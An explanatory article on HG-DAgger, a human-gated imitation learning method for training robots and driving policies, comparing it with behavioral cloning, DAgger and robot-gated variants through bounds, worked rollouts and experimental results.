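# HG-DAgger and human-gated interactive imitation learning

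## Background: why a robot that imitates needs correction

HG-DAgger, short for human-gated DAgger, is a method for training a robot while a person watches it work. The robot acts by itself until the person sees it getting into trouble, takes control and steers it back to safety. The person then hands control back, and the recordings of these corrections become new training data. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) introduced the method in *HG-DAgger* and tried it on a driving task.

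HG-DAgger is a form of imitation learning, in which a robot learns a task from examples of someone doing it. Many tasks are easier to show than to specify. For example, a person can easily pick up a cup, but it is hard to write a numerical score that rewards only good grasps. The person who supervises the robot and can control it is called the expert, and the policy being trained is called the novice. A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions.

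### Behavioral cloning and compounding error

The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioral cloning. An expert does the task while a computer records what the robot's sensors observe (o) and what the expert does (a) at each moment. Training then adjusts the policy π to bring its outputs close to the recorded actions, typically by minimizing the average of ‖π(o) − a‖² over all recorded pairs. This is supervised learning on the expert's data, and the policy never acts while it trains.

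Kelly and colleagues used a car 1.5 metres wide and a lane 3 metres wide, which leaves 75 centimetres on each side when the car is centred. Suppose an expert drives for an hour, staying close to the middle, and a policy cloned from the recordings reproduces that steering well but imperfectly. If a small error leaves the car pointing one degree to the left at 5 metres per second, it drifts almost 9 centimetres sideways every second and crosses the lane marking after about nine seconds. Well before that, the camera shows a view of the road that the expert's recordings hardly contain, so training has not determined what the network should do there. It may steer back or further left, and each new error takes the car to views even less like the recordings. Researchers call this compounding error and its cause covariate shift, which means that the policy visits different states from those on which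 it trained.

Recording a better driver can make the problem worse. Zhang and Cho (2016) point out in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that a good driver avoids any state likely to end in a crash, so the recordings cover fewer states than an imperfect policy will reach.

Neural-network driving has had this problem from the start. Around 1990, Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* described ALVINN, a small network that learned to steer a converted Chevy van from about five minutes of watching a person drive. Pomerleau saw that someone who keeps to the centre of the road never demonstrates how to get back there, so he used software to create the missing views. The software shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, as if the van stood up to 1.25 metres to one side or pointed up to 6 degrees off course,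 and a simple steering model calculated the correction for each. That was enough for road following at up to 20 miles per hour. But the method requires knowing exactly how the camera sits relative to the ground and having a formula for the correct steering. For example, a formula that aims the van at a point further down the road doesn't cover how to avoid a parked car.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound on how fast the errors can grow. Suppose that a policy picks a wrong action with probability ε per step on the expert's own states, and that the task lasts T steps. The chance that it ever makes a first mistake is at most Tε. In the worst case, it then gets every remaining step wrong, which adds at most T further mistakes. The expected total is therefore bounded by T × Tε, or T²ε. For example, half a minute of driving at 20 decisions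 per second is 600 steps. With an error rate of one in ten thousand, independent mistakes would add up to an average of 0.06 per run, while the compounding bound is 36.

That is a worst case, and theorists disagree about how much it matters. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the quadratic growth is partly due to the choice of training loss. If training maximizes the probability that the policy assigns to the expert's actions, one network serves all time steps, and that network can represent a deterministic expert exactly, then cloning scales with T no worse than the interactive methods do. In their tests on a simulated walking robot, longer tasks did not hurt the clone's performance. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reply that such results require a kind of exact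 agreement with the expert that is unachievable when actions are continuous, as steering angles are. They construct problems in which any smooth, deterministic imitator does exponentially worse in T when it acts than its training error suggests, even though the system itself damps out disturbances. If the system may be unstable, every method that learns from expert recordings alone has this problem. These are constructed cases too, but steering is continuous and real policies do not represent their experts exactly, so for a car it seems right to assume by default that errors will compound.

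In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) had a person steer a kart around a floating track in the video game Super Tux Kart, where a driver who leaves the road falls off. They trained a linear controller to imitate the steering and counted its falls per lap. Training on more expert laps did not reduce the falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to recover.

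### The DAgger loop

If the data lack the states the novice reaches, the obvious fix is to let the novice reach them and ask the expert what to do there. Ross and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), which works as follows.

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a first novice by behavioral cloning.
2. Run the robot under a mixture of the two. At each time step the robot executes the expert's action with probability β and the novice's with probability 1 − β.
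3. Label every state the robot visited with the action the expert would take there, including the states in which the novice was acting.
4. Add these labelled states to all the data from before.
5. Retrain the novice on everything, lower β, and return to step 2.

A round is one pass through steps 2 to 5 (Kelly and colleagues call it an epoch). A rollout is one run of the robot, from the start until it finishes or fails. After the last round, the user keeps the novice that did best in validation.

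In the second round of the lane example, the novice might drift until the car is 40 centimetres left of centre. The expert turns the wheel to the right. The coin flip has given the novice control at that moment, so the expert's turn does not move the car, but the data gains the pair "view from 40 centimetres left, steer right", which the hour of good driving never produced.

β sets how often the expert's action moves the robot. The expert labels every step whatever the value of β. At β = 1 the expert always drives, which makes DAgger behavioral cloning with more data, and at β = 0 the novice always drives while the expert only labels. Ross and colleagues usually started at 1 and dropped to 0 after the first round, though their theory requires only that the average of β over the rounds tend to zero. In a second test, on the platform game Super Mario Bros., halving β each round did slightly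 better than dropping it at once (an average distance of 3,030 per stage against 2,980), possibly because the early novices kept getting stuck against the same obstacles and filled the data with near-identical frames. Multiplying β by 0.9 each round improved performance clearly more slowly.

DAgger stopped the novice from falling off the kart track, which extra expert laps could not do. With one lap of new data per round, the novice almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never fell off after 15.

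The accompanying guarantee replaces T²ε with roughly uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can worsen the total result if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For a car that has drifted half a metre, u is small because a competent driver can steer it back to the middle within a few steps. If a mistake cannot be corrected, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is then no better than the one for cloning. In the new bound, ε is the error that the best available policy makes on the states the novices visited, and a weak network may not be able to keep that error low. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) rightly warns that such bounds depend on their assumptions and do not guarantee results for a particular finite dataset.

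DAgger's practical weakness is step 3. The expert in the Mario test was a planning program, which can supply any number of labels, but a person can't. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, calculate that a 30-second task on a robot controlled 20 times a second needs 600 labels per rollout, and the person has to guess the right motor command for each one while the robot doesn't respond. Labeling live, with hands on a wheel that only sometimes controls the car, causes other problems, which were Kelly and colleagues' main reason for developing a new method.

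### Three kinds of gate

Step 2 requires a gate, which determines at each moment whether the expert or the novice controls the robot. Methods descended from DAgger differ mostly in what they use as the gate.

DAgger's own gate is a weighted coin toss that ignores the situation. β is the same on an empty straight as it is two metres behind a parked car, so the novice is just as likely to get control when it is about to do something dangerous.

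In a robot-gated method, the system decides when the expert takes over. SafeDAgger, from Zhang and Cho, trains a second network alongside the novice to predict from the camera image, without querying the expert, whether the novice's steering would differ from the expert's by more than a set threshold. When the network predicts a large difference, the expert drives, and only the states it flags are added to the training data. Zhang and Cho tested this in a racing simulator, with a rule-based controller standing in for the human. They set the threshold so that about a fifth of the initial examples counted as unsafe. Even a novice trained only by behavioral cloning then completed its test laps without fault, with the controller driving 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic. After three rounds, the novice drove perfectly by itself. However, a human can't take over instantly as the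 simulated controller did. Zhang and Cho also made one run in which the network predicted the deviation a second ahead, and they saw a similar trend.

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, argue that no single threshold on disagreement is right everywhere, because a small deviation from the expert's steering may be fatal near a wall and a large one harmless on an open road. An untrained novice will also sometimes agree with the expert by luck in unfamiliar states. They therefore use an ensemble of networks trained on the same data as the novice, and measure its uncertainty, which they call doubt, by the spread of the networks' outputs. The novice acts only if its average action is close to the expert's and its doubt is below a second threshold. On a simulated running robot, using the doubt rule alone produced a better novice than using the disagreement rule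 alone, for the same loss of performance during training. They reason that experts avoid danger, so unfamiliar states are probably riskier. They concede that this fails where the task leads close to danger, and they had no method for choosing the thresholds. They also introduced the term "permitted set" for the states in which a gate lets the novice act. Kelly and colleagues adopted both terms, but in HG-DAgger the expert's judgment defines the permitted set.

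Researchers are still developing robot gating, largely because it could free the expert from constant watching. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) uses a general-purpose model of task progress to detect failures and call the human. Setting thresholds is a recurring problem, and *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) observes that earlier methods need tuning for each task or a hand-picked rate of intervention.

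A human-gated method leaves the decision to the expert, who watches the rollout, takes control on seeing a problem and gives it back when the problem is over. HG-DAgger is the standard example. Nobody has to set a threshold before the novice can drive, and the expert can catch the errors a robot gate is most likely to miss, which are those the novice makes with full confidence. In the lane example, the expert sees the car edging left and takes the wheel, even if an uncertainty score would have been low. However, the expert has to watch all the time and react fast enough.

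*Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2009) describes the closest predecessor to HG-DAgger. The robot stopped to ask for help when it was unsure, and the teacher could also correct it at any time. Each correction was a single discrete choice (forward, left or right in their driving simulator) that the algorithm afterwards attached to the state where the mistake began, whereas in HG-DAgger the expert takes over and drives.

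As an alternative to a gate, *BlenDAgger* (2026) continuously mixes the person's commands with the policy's, so that neither has sole control.

### Action chunks and VLA policies

The policies described so far pick one action at a time, but most current robot policies predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, from a single observation and execute all or part of it before observing again. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly every large robot-training effort since 2023 works this way, including work on vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which are large pretrained models that map camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. Chunking reduces compounding error. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior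 Cloning* (2025) proves that with long enough chunks the error stays limited however long the task, provided the system is stable by itself. A car with its steering held slightly off centre is not stable in that sense, because it leaves the lane. Chunks also complicate a takeover, because an expert may seize control halfway through a sequence that the policy has already planned.

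## The HG-DAgger procedure step by step

Kelly and colleagues present HG-DAgger as a 15-line algorithm for a policy that picks one action at a time. It requires an expert, an initial novice policy, and the demonstrations used to train that novice by behavioral cloning. The user chooses the number of rounds, K, and the number of rollouts per round, M.

1. Put the behavioral-cloning recordings into the training set D.
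2. Start a rollout with the novice in control while the expert watches.
3. When the robot enters a state that the expert considers unsafe, the expert takes control.
4. At every time step of the takeover, record what the novice's sensors observe and what the expert does. Record no training data while the novice is in control.
5. When the robot is back in a safe and stable state, the expert returns control and the rollout continues. Steps 3 to 5 repeat as often as necessary.
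6. After M rollouts, add the new recordings to D and train the next novice on all of D.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until K rounds are complete, and keep the last novice.

The algorithm also logs the novice's doubt at the start of each takeover. It uses these values to set a threshold for judging where the finished policy is unsafe, but does not use them in training.

The novice policy stays fixed within a round. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps this design for precise robot-arm tasks so that the robot behaves predictably while it works and all the outcomes of a round come from one policy. Waiting for the end of a round is less practical with a large fleet, so *Learning from Fleet Experience* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains the policy while the robots are still collecting data and sends them new weights at intervals. Otherwise the order of the steps has changed little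 since 2018. RLinf's *Using HG-DAgger with Franka*, a software guide for a robot arm, starts with demonstrations, moves to supervised training, and then runs rollouts in which the software saves only the expert's steps.

### Why the first novice needs training

Kelly and colleagues start from behavioral cloning because an untrained network would steer the car off the road almost at once. The expert would spend the first round rescuing it from states that no trained policy reaches, so the recordings would be of little use later. Ross and colleagues give a similar reason for letting the expert drive in DAgger's early rounds.

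However, the first novice doesn't have to be good. *Pixel-UMI* (2026) describes a robot whose first policy learned from recordings of people, not of the robot. Such recordings don't fully specify what the robot should do when it presses against objects, so the policy may struggle with a task like folding a cardboard box. But it makes roughly the right movements, and correcting those is easier for an operator than controlling the robot for the whole task.

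### The gate and the data

The permitted set, P, contains the states that the expert judges safe enough for the novice to keep control. The gate g is 0 inside this set and 1 outside it:

g(x) = 1 if x is not in P, and 0 if x is in P

Here x is the full state of the robot and its surroundings. If o is the observation that the novice receives in that state, π_H the human expert and π_N the current novice, then the combined policy that controls the robot in round i is

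πᵢ(x) = g(x) · π_H(x) + (1 − g(x)) · π_N(o)

Since g is always 0 or 1, one of the two terms vanishes at every time step, and the robot executes either the expert's action or the novice's, never a mixture. Putting a coin toss that comes up 1 with probability β in place of g(x) gives the rollout policy of plain DAgger. The data from round i are

Dᵢ = { (o, π_H(x)) : x visited in round i and g(x) = 1 }

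which means one pair of observation and expert action for each time step of each takeover.

The software checks whether the expert has control and never computes g. This affects the data because people don't follow the formula exactly. Under the formula, the novice gets control back as soon as the car re-enters P. A driver who takes the wheel 40 centimetres off centre will probably keep it until the car is nearly in the middle, so the data will also include the expert's driving through states where the novice was allowed to act a moment earlier.

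The behavioral-cloning recordings show the path the expert normally takes, and each round adds routes back to that path from places where the novice left it. Kelly and colleagues expect the novice to learn from the recordings and corrections together how to stabilize itself around the demonstrated path. If that works, a steering error takes the car to a state the data cover, and the action learned there moves it towards states they cover even better, so the error stops compounding. No proof accompanies this argument. DAgger's guarantee does not carry over directly, because it assumes an expert label for every state the robot visits, and HG-DAgger labels only the takeovers.

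### What the expert sees and the novice doesn't

In the equations, the expert's input is x and the novice's is only o, because a person has many sources of information that the policy lacks. In Kelly and colleagues' driving task, the human driver saw the whole road, while the novice received seven numbers: the car's position across the road, its heading, its speed, the distances to the two edges of its lane, and the distance to the nearest car ahead in each lane.

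Each recorded pair therefore matches the novice's observation with an action that the expert may have based on information missing from that observation. Suppose the expert sometimes steers 10 degrees to the left because of a second parked car beyond the nearest one, and otherwise goes straight on. If the seven numbers are identical in both situations and each is equally common, a network trained on squared error learns to steer 5 degrees to the left every time, which is wrong in both. In general, such a network learns the average of the expert's actions over all the states that produce the same observation.

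*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) gives an example in which imitation fails even without averaging steering angles. A goal lies at one end of a corridor. The teacher knows which end, but the student starts in the middle and sees only a few squares around itself. Imitating the teacher makes the student go left or right with equal probability at each step until an end comes into view. It would do better to choose one direction and stick to it. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes a case in which a person moves around an obstacle that the robot can't detect, and the robot learns to make the detour even when nothing is there.

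More takeovers don't solve this problem, because none of the recordings contain the missing information. The user can add a sensor, or the expert can try to steer only in response to things the robot's sensors detect.

### A worked rollout

The following invented rollout uses the same lane as before, with 75 centimetres free on each side of a centred car, and has 20 time steps of half a second each. Positive numbers mean the car is left of centre.

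| Time steps | Distance from centre (cm) | In control | HG-DAgger | Plain DAgger on the same path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 0, 2, 6, 12, 20, 30 | Novice | Discards 6 | Records 6 |
| 7–11 | 40, 42, 34, 20, 8 | Expert | Records 5 | Records 5 |
| 12–16 | 3, 0, −6, −15, −27 | Novice | Discards 5 | Records 5 |
| 17–19 | −38, −33, −18 | Expert | Records 3 | Records 3 |
| 20 | −6 | Novice | Discards 1 | Records 1 |

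The car drifts left, and the expert takes the wheel at step 7. The car moves out a little further before the steering takes effect, then the expert brings it back and lets go after step 11. The novice then drifts right, and the expert takes over again for steps 17 to 19. HG-DAgger adds the 8 pairs from these steps to the training set. The other 12 steps have no expert action to record because the expert was only watching.

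Plain DAgger would have recorded an expert action at all 20 steps, but with β at 0, turning the wheel at step 7 would not have steered the car. If the car had kept drifting at 10 centimetres a step, it would have crossed the lane marking between steps 10 and 11, and the remaining labels would have come from outside the lane.

Plain DAgger would have recorded what to do at steps 4 to 6, when the error was still small. HG-DAgger has no data from those steps. Its only pair from 20 centimetres left of centre comes from step 10, when the car was already returning to centre and the expert was straightening the wheel. A novice trained on these 8 pairs might still drift to 40 centimetres before correcting itself, and so weave down the lane. How far it strays depends partly on how much drift the expert tolerated.

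Ankile and colleagues make the same point about robot arms. A correction starts from a mistake, so it teaches the policy how to recover from the mistake but not how to avoid it. If the robot drops an object, the expert shows it how to pick the object up again, but the more useful lesson is how to carry it without dropping it. In such cases their operators finish the takeover, put everything back in its starting position and demonstrate the whole task from there. When the robot had to insert a marker pen into a holder, it succeeded 38% of the time after the first round with these extra demonstrations and 14% without them. After the second round the success rates were nearly the same (47% against 48%), so the demonstrations seem to help mainly while the policy is still weak.

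### What the procedure leaves to the user

The algorithm does not specify when to take over, when to return control, how many rounds to run or when to stop.

The hardest of these decisions is when to take over. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), a person reviews failed rollouts and marks the first deviation that caused the failure. An expert watching live doesn't yet know which deviations will matter. Hugging Face's *Human-In-the-Loop Data Collection*, a guide to the company's robot-learning software, advises taking over when the robot hesitates, leaves the expected path or is about to make an irreversible mistake.

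An expert can also take over too early. In *TimelyDAgger*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had a scripted expert take over a simulated drawer task at one of six fixed moments and complete the rest, keeping the number of expert actions used for training the same in each case. Success after retraining was 42% if the expert took over immediately and 78% if it took over at step 80, presumably because much of the data from an immediate takeover covers things the policy can already do. Waiting for signs of failure also worked poorly in simulation. Zhao and colleagues used a rule that did this as a stand-in for a human supervisor, and in 12 of 15 comparisons the resulting policy did worse than one trained on complete demonstrations. When a real robot had to plug in a cable, though, human-gated takeovers did better than complete demonstrations, so a human supervisor may do better than the simulated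 results suggest.

Kelly and colleagues require only that the system be in a safe and stable state when the expert returns control. This is clear enough when driving in a lane, where steering back to the middle both undoes the error and continues the task. With a robot arm, these can be separate movements. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tell the expert to move the robot back to a familiar position and then complete the current part of the task, after which the rollout ends. They reason that if it continued, later parts of the task would start from situations the expert had helped create, which the policy might not reach by itself. In a simulated assembly task, ending the rollout gave better results than continuing it, for the same amount of data. The two-part takeovers also outperformed HG-DAgger on their real tasks, such as putting a shirt on a hanger. Hugging Face recommends the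 same two movements but lets the policy continue afterwards.

The number of rounds needed varies with the task. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* reports three rounds of 40 corrections each, and *Pixel-UMI* reports two rounds of 60 for each of two tasks, box folding and hanging up a jacket. Hu and colleagues ran six to ten rounds for their long two-armed tasks. The gains can shrink quickly. In *SteerUMI* (2026), HG-DAgger reached a task score of 0.84 after one round and only 0.88 after three, although each round took about 150 minutes to collect.

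The algorithm also doesn't specify where rollouts start, and later rounds may be more productive if the user chooses the starting positions. Ankile and colleagues describe a policy that succeeded 86% of the time and had 95% of its failures in a quarter of the starting positions. Because the expert would have nothing to correct in most rollouts if the starts were evenly spread, they begin some of each round's rollouts where the policy has just failed.

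A natural time to stop is when the expert rarely needs to take over. In the last round of Kelly and colleagues' experiments, the novice mostly stayed out of unsafe states without help, and the round produced fewer labels than the others. But takeovers can also become rarer because the expert is paying less attention. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, point out that people come to trust an improving policy to fix its own small mistakes. Testing each novice without help is a safer guide than counting takeovers. Ankile and colleagues do this with 50 rollouts per round from new starting positions.

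Such tests also show which novice to keep. HG-DAgger returns the last one, which is not always the best. On three of their harder tasks, Yu and colleagues found that HG-DAgger with data from a single robot could leave the policy worse than before the corrections.

All these choices assume an expert who can react in time. Kelly and colleagues state that HG-DAgger is unsuitable for tasks in which the expert cannot quickly recognize and react to danger. A slow expert makes training unsafe and also worsens the data. When Zhu and colleagues had people supervise a simulated car, the supervisors sometimes reacted too late, or noticed a mistake but waited to see whether the car would recover. To measure the effect of such delays, the researchers trained a simulated humanoid with HG-DAgger on equally large data sets from a scripted expert that took over with different delays. The average reward was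 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones.

Some systems reduce the need for quick reactions by letting the expert rewind the robot. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) describes a robot that stores its last five seconds of movement, so that an operator who notices a problem late can return it to an earlier position and take over from there. This works only if the robot can retrace its movements safely, which a car in traffic cannot do.

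## Why the expert gets sole control: the case against labeling while the novice drives

HG-DAgger discards the steps in which the novice drives, which DAgger would have labeled. Kelly and colleagues accept this loss because they expect people to label poorly when not in control.

Kelly and colleagues start from the premise that people control a vehicle well only if they get feedback from their own actions. In DAgger with β at 0, the expert gets none, because the car never carries out the expert's commands. With β between 0 and 1, control switches at random between expert and novice, which keeps interrupting the feedback. This feels like lag in the steering, so the expert turns the wheel further than usual, and the novice learns to imitate the exaggerated turns. Kelly and colleagues compare this to flying, where a pilot who knows that an automatic system shares the controls often responds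 more strongly, and the two can work against each other. They add that switching between two controllers can destabilize a vehicle even if each is stable by itself, and that giving an untrained novice control is dangerous.

A higher β gives the driver more control, but at β = 1 DAgger is behavioral cloning. Kelly and colleagues doubt that anyone can choose a good schedule for β in advance, and finding one by trial and error would mean testing bad schedules on a real car.

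### How often the coin toss interrupts the driver

For their comparison, Kelly and colleagues ran DAgger with β = 0.85 in the first round and multiplied it by 0.85 after each round. If the driver is chosen independently at each time step, control switches between consecutive steps with probability 2β(1 − β), split equally between switches to the novice and switches to the expert. Each time the expert takes control, they keep it for 1/(1 − β) steps on average.

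| Round | β | Chance that control changes hands between two steps | Average stretch of expert control (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 1.8 |

At an assumed 20 steps per second, control would switch between the expert and the novice about 5 times a second in the first round and 10 times a second in the last. The expert's average stretch of control would shrink from a third of a second to less than a tenth, which is too short to see how steering affects the car.

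Overcorrection seems a more likely problem than the delay itself, however. In round five, a driver who turns the wheel waits an average of only 1.25 steps, or about 0.06 seconds, before the car first responds. But if the driver steers 10 degrees to the right while the novice keeps the wheels straight, the car averages only 4.4 degrees over many steps. To average 10, the driver has to steer 22.5 degrees, which DAgger records as the correct action.

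The coin toss that decides who drives is also optional. If β drops to 0 after the first round, as Ross and colleagues usually set it, control never switches between expert and novice during a rollout, so the objections about interruption and switching no longer apply. But from then on the human driver gets no feedback at all.

### Do people label worse without control?

*Model-Based Prediction of Operation Consequences When Driving a Car* provides evidence from outside robotics that feedback matters. Participants became worse at following a moving target when they could see less of the results of their own actions. With enough practice they could still do the task, so people can partly overcome a lack of feedback.

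The closest observations come from *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues, 2012), which used DAgger with a human pilot to train a small drone to fly between trees using one camera. After the first round, the drone flew itself while the pilot moved a joystick to indicate where it should have gone. The pilot could easily choose left or right but found it hard to judge how far to turn, and without any response from the drone often signaled too sharp a turn. The pilot also reacted late when the drone swerved unexpectedly, especially at higher speeds. Kelly and colleagues would predict the excessive turns, but the late labels come from human reaction time, not from a feeling that the controls are slow. Ross and colleagues describe both problems but did not measure them.

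Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) measured label quality in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*. They compared human-centric sampling, in which a person demonstrates the task by controlling the robot, with robot-centric sampling, in which the robot acts and a person labels the states it reaches. Ten students taught a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. Each gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller, then gave 40 more and, separately, labeled 40 rollouts over two rounds of DAgger. The networks trained on demonstrations alone succeeded about 60% of the time, and those trained partly on labels succeeded about 40% of the time.

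To find out why, Laskey and colleagues had five of the participants control the robot and then try to reproduce their own commands in the labeling interface. The correlation between the original commands and the labels was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for extending or retracting the arm. Some of the mismatch may come from the change of device, since people labeled with a mouse, but 0.22 is very low for someone trying to repeat their own actions.

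Bad labels may not account for the whole gap in success. The robot-centric rollouts also took the arm to places from which it had to back up or change direction sharply, and these movements may be harder to learn. Networks trained on these rollouts had larger errors on held-out data collected the same way (3.4 against 2.1 millimetres). Laskey and colleagues show in a simulated example that this difficulty can hurt performance even if every label is correct. A point mass had to reach a goal, and in one region it behaved as if it were four times heavier. The expert never entered that region, but the novice did, and a single linear policy could not fit the correct actions both inside and outside it. Learning from demonstrations reached the expert's level of performance in this example, but DAgger didn't. But in 100 simulated grid worlds with a perfect expert, DAgger did better than learning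 from demonstrations with a simple linear learner and equally well with a more flexible one.

This experiment supports HG-DAgger only indirectly. The participants labeled half-speed videos after the run, so the experiment can't show that shared control causes lag. The best-performing method was plain demonstration, with no takeovers. HG-DAgger also collects data in states that the novice reached by mistake, so it may have some of the same difficulty with complicated recoveries.

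Kelly and colleagues did not measure lag. They saw DAgger's learning curves become unstable in later rounds and hypothesized that drivers had begun to perceive lag and give worse labels. Even if the labels were good, the instability could have come from the harder states that the novice reached. From round three to round five, the novice's share of the driving rose from 39% to 56%, while control changed hands only slightly more often. Later papers often cite the premise that switching control harms the expert's labels without testing it. For example, *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) adopts human gating on the grounds that switching at each time step "may make it hard" for the expert to demonstrate.

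### Sole control does not guarantee good labels

Kelly and colleagues expect high-quality labels from an expert with uninterrupted control. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) tested this for takeovers in *Q-OIL*. Eight people with teleoperation experience supervised a simulated arm in three tasks while it learned by trial and error. The researchers separately trained a near-optimal policy for each task and used it to estimate how many steps from the goal each action left the robot. They divided this by the number of steps that would remain after the best action, so a score of 1 is perfect. Ordinary demonstrations averaged 1.91 and takeover actions averaged 3.16. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than when the person took control.

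These scores partly reflect where takeovers happen. People take control when the robot is stuck, which is harder than starting a demonstration from the beginning, and some of the lost progress may be deliberate caution. Teegavarapu and colleagues didn't collect labels from people without control, so takeovers may still produce better labels. But their results contradict the assumption that an expert in full control acts almost optimally. Depending on the participant, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections.

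Control devices also affect the recorded data. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reports that operators slow down for fine adjustments near a target, so a policy trained on the raw recordings learns to move slowly there. The remedy is to keep the operator's path but space the points along it according to the policy's own step length.

### Can switching destabilize the car?

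An invented example shows that the claim about switching is mathematically correct. Suppose p and q measure a vehicle's deviation from where it should be, and both start at 1. At every step, controller A changes them to 0.5p + 2q and 0.5q, while controller B changes them to 0.5p and 2p + 0.5q. After ten steps of A alone, p is 0.04 and q is almost zero. B alone gives the same result with p and q exchanged. If A and B alternate, however, q reaches 5.25 after two steps and 23.6 after four, and the error keeps growing about 4.5-fold every two steps, because each controller enlarges the part of the error that the other shrinks. The error also grows in the long run if a fair coin toss picks the controller at each step.

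*On the stability of planar randomly switched systems* (2012) gives examples of this kind for independent random choices, like DAgger's coin tosses. Stability also depends on the switching rate. According to *Sensitivity to switching rates in stochastically switched ODEs* (2013), a system is stable under slow switching if the individual controllers are stable, and under fast switching if their average is. At medium rates, it can diverge even if the controllers and their average are all stable.

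These results are for linear systems with fixed rules, whereas a human driver adapts, and Kelly and colleagues don't show that their car was ever close to this kind of instability. The results are still a reason for caution about frequent switching, and HG-DAgger switches much less often. But the guarantee for slow switching requires both controllers to be stable. An early novice often isn't, and HG-DAgger relies on the expert to notice this.

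### Labeling after the run

Most of the problems with live labeling disappear if the expert labels a recording afterwards. The novice drives the whole rollout, so control never switches and the expert perceives no lag. The expert can also slow the video down. For the drone, Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues replayed the camera images at a third of normal speed. They also drew a line on the image that moved with the joystick and showed roughly where the drone would go, which replaced some of the missing feedback.

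The method worked. In an indoor test with artificial trees, the pilot no longer had to intervene after three rounds. In a dense forest, the trained drone flew about 40 metres on average before a failure, compared with about 80 for the human pilot. But slowed video and an overlay don't always suffice, since Laskey and colleagues used both and still got poor labels. The drone's pilot chose only one number, the sideways speed, while their participants had to judge two movements of a robot arm.

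The main advantage of offline labels is coverage, including of small errors like those HG-DAgger discarded in the worked rollout. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) compares labels from a teacher's own runs with labels from states the student policy had visited. With 26,373 labels, a robot policy succeeded in 66.7% of test scenes using the teacher's runs and 87.8% using the student's states. Increasing the labels from the teacher's runs to 111,555 raised success only to 78.8%. This is strong evidence for collecting labels in states the novice visits, but it doesn't show that a person could supply them accurately.

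The effort these labels take depends on the task. Mandlekar and colleagues describe a 30-second rollout with 600 labels. A person who chose each action separately, at five seconds each, would take 50 minutes to label it. With a joystick and a replay at a third of normal speed, it would take 90 seconds. Joystick labeling is practical for steering a car or drone, but much harder for a robot arm, where the person has to specify movement and rotation in three dimensions and a small error can make an insertion fail.

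An HG-DAgger expert works only for the 30 seconds of the rollout. If takeovers fill 40% of that time, as in the worked example, the rollout produces 240 labels. If a better novice needs help only 5% of the time, the rollout produces 30. Offline labeling produces 600 in either case, though many of them will repeat actions the novice has already learned.

Other methods get more from the data without more human labor. *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (2021) keeps the human labels but tries to infer each person's style. Li, Della Santina and Kober (2026), in *Old Experience, New Lessons*, use later versions of the policy to label states from earlier rollouts in which no human intervened. They accept a new label only if at least ten later versions roughly agree on it, and they treat it as the centre of a range of acceptable actions. On a real robot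 that picked tomatoes, the full method succeeded in 80% of 20 trials, compared with 60% without the relabeling and 40% for the method they built on.

The safeguards are essential. Without the agreement check, success on a simulated assembly task fell from 98.9% to 9.5%. Policies can make the same mistake, and training on that mistake reinforces it.

### Safety during training and safety afterwards

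Kelly and colleagues also argue that giving the expert sole control is safer. Safety during training is a separate question from the safety of the finished policy.

During training, HG-DAgger has a clear advantage over DAgger, which picks the expert or the novice at random to drive at each step. An expert who sees a parked car ahead may need the wheel for a full second, which is 20 steps at 20 steps per second. If DAgger picks the expert with probability β = 0.44, the chance that the expert gets all of the next 20 steps is less than one in ten million. HG-DAgger lets the expert take the wheel and keep it for the full second.

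An emergency override can provide the same protection without changing how the labels are collected. The drone was trained with DAgger, but its pilot could still take over or force a landing to avoid a crash. Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues argue that DAgger's guarantee still holds with such overrides if some learnable policy can stay within the safe region. Whether a comparable guarantee holds for HG-DAgger is an open question.

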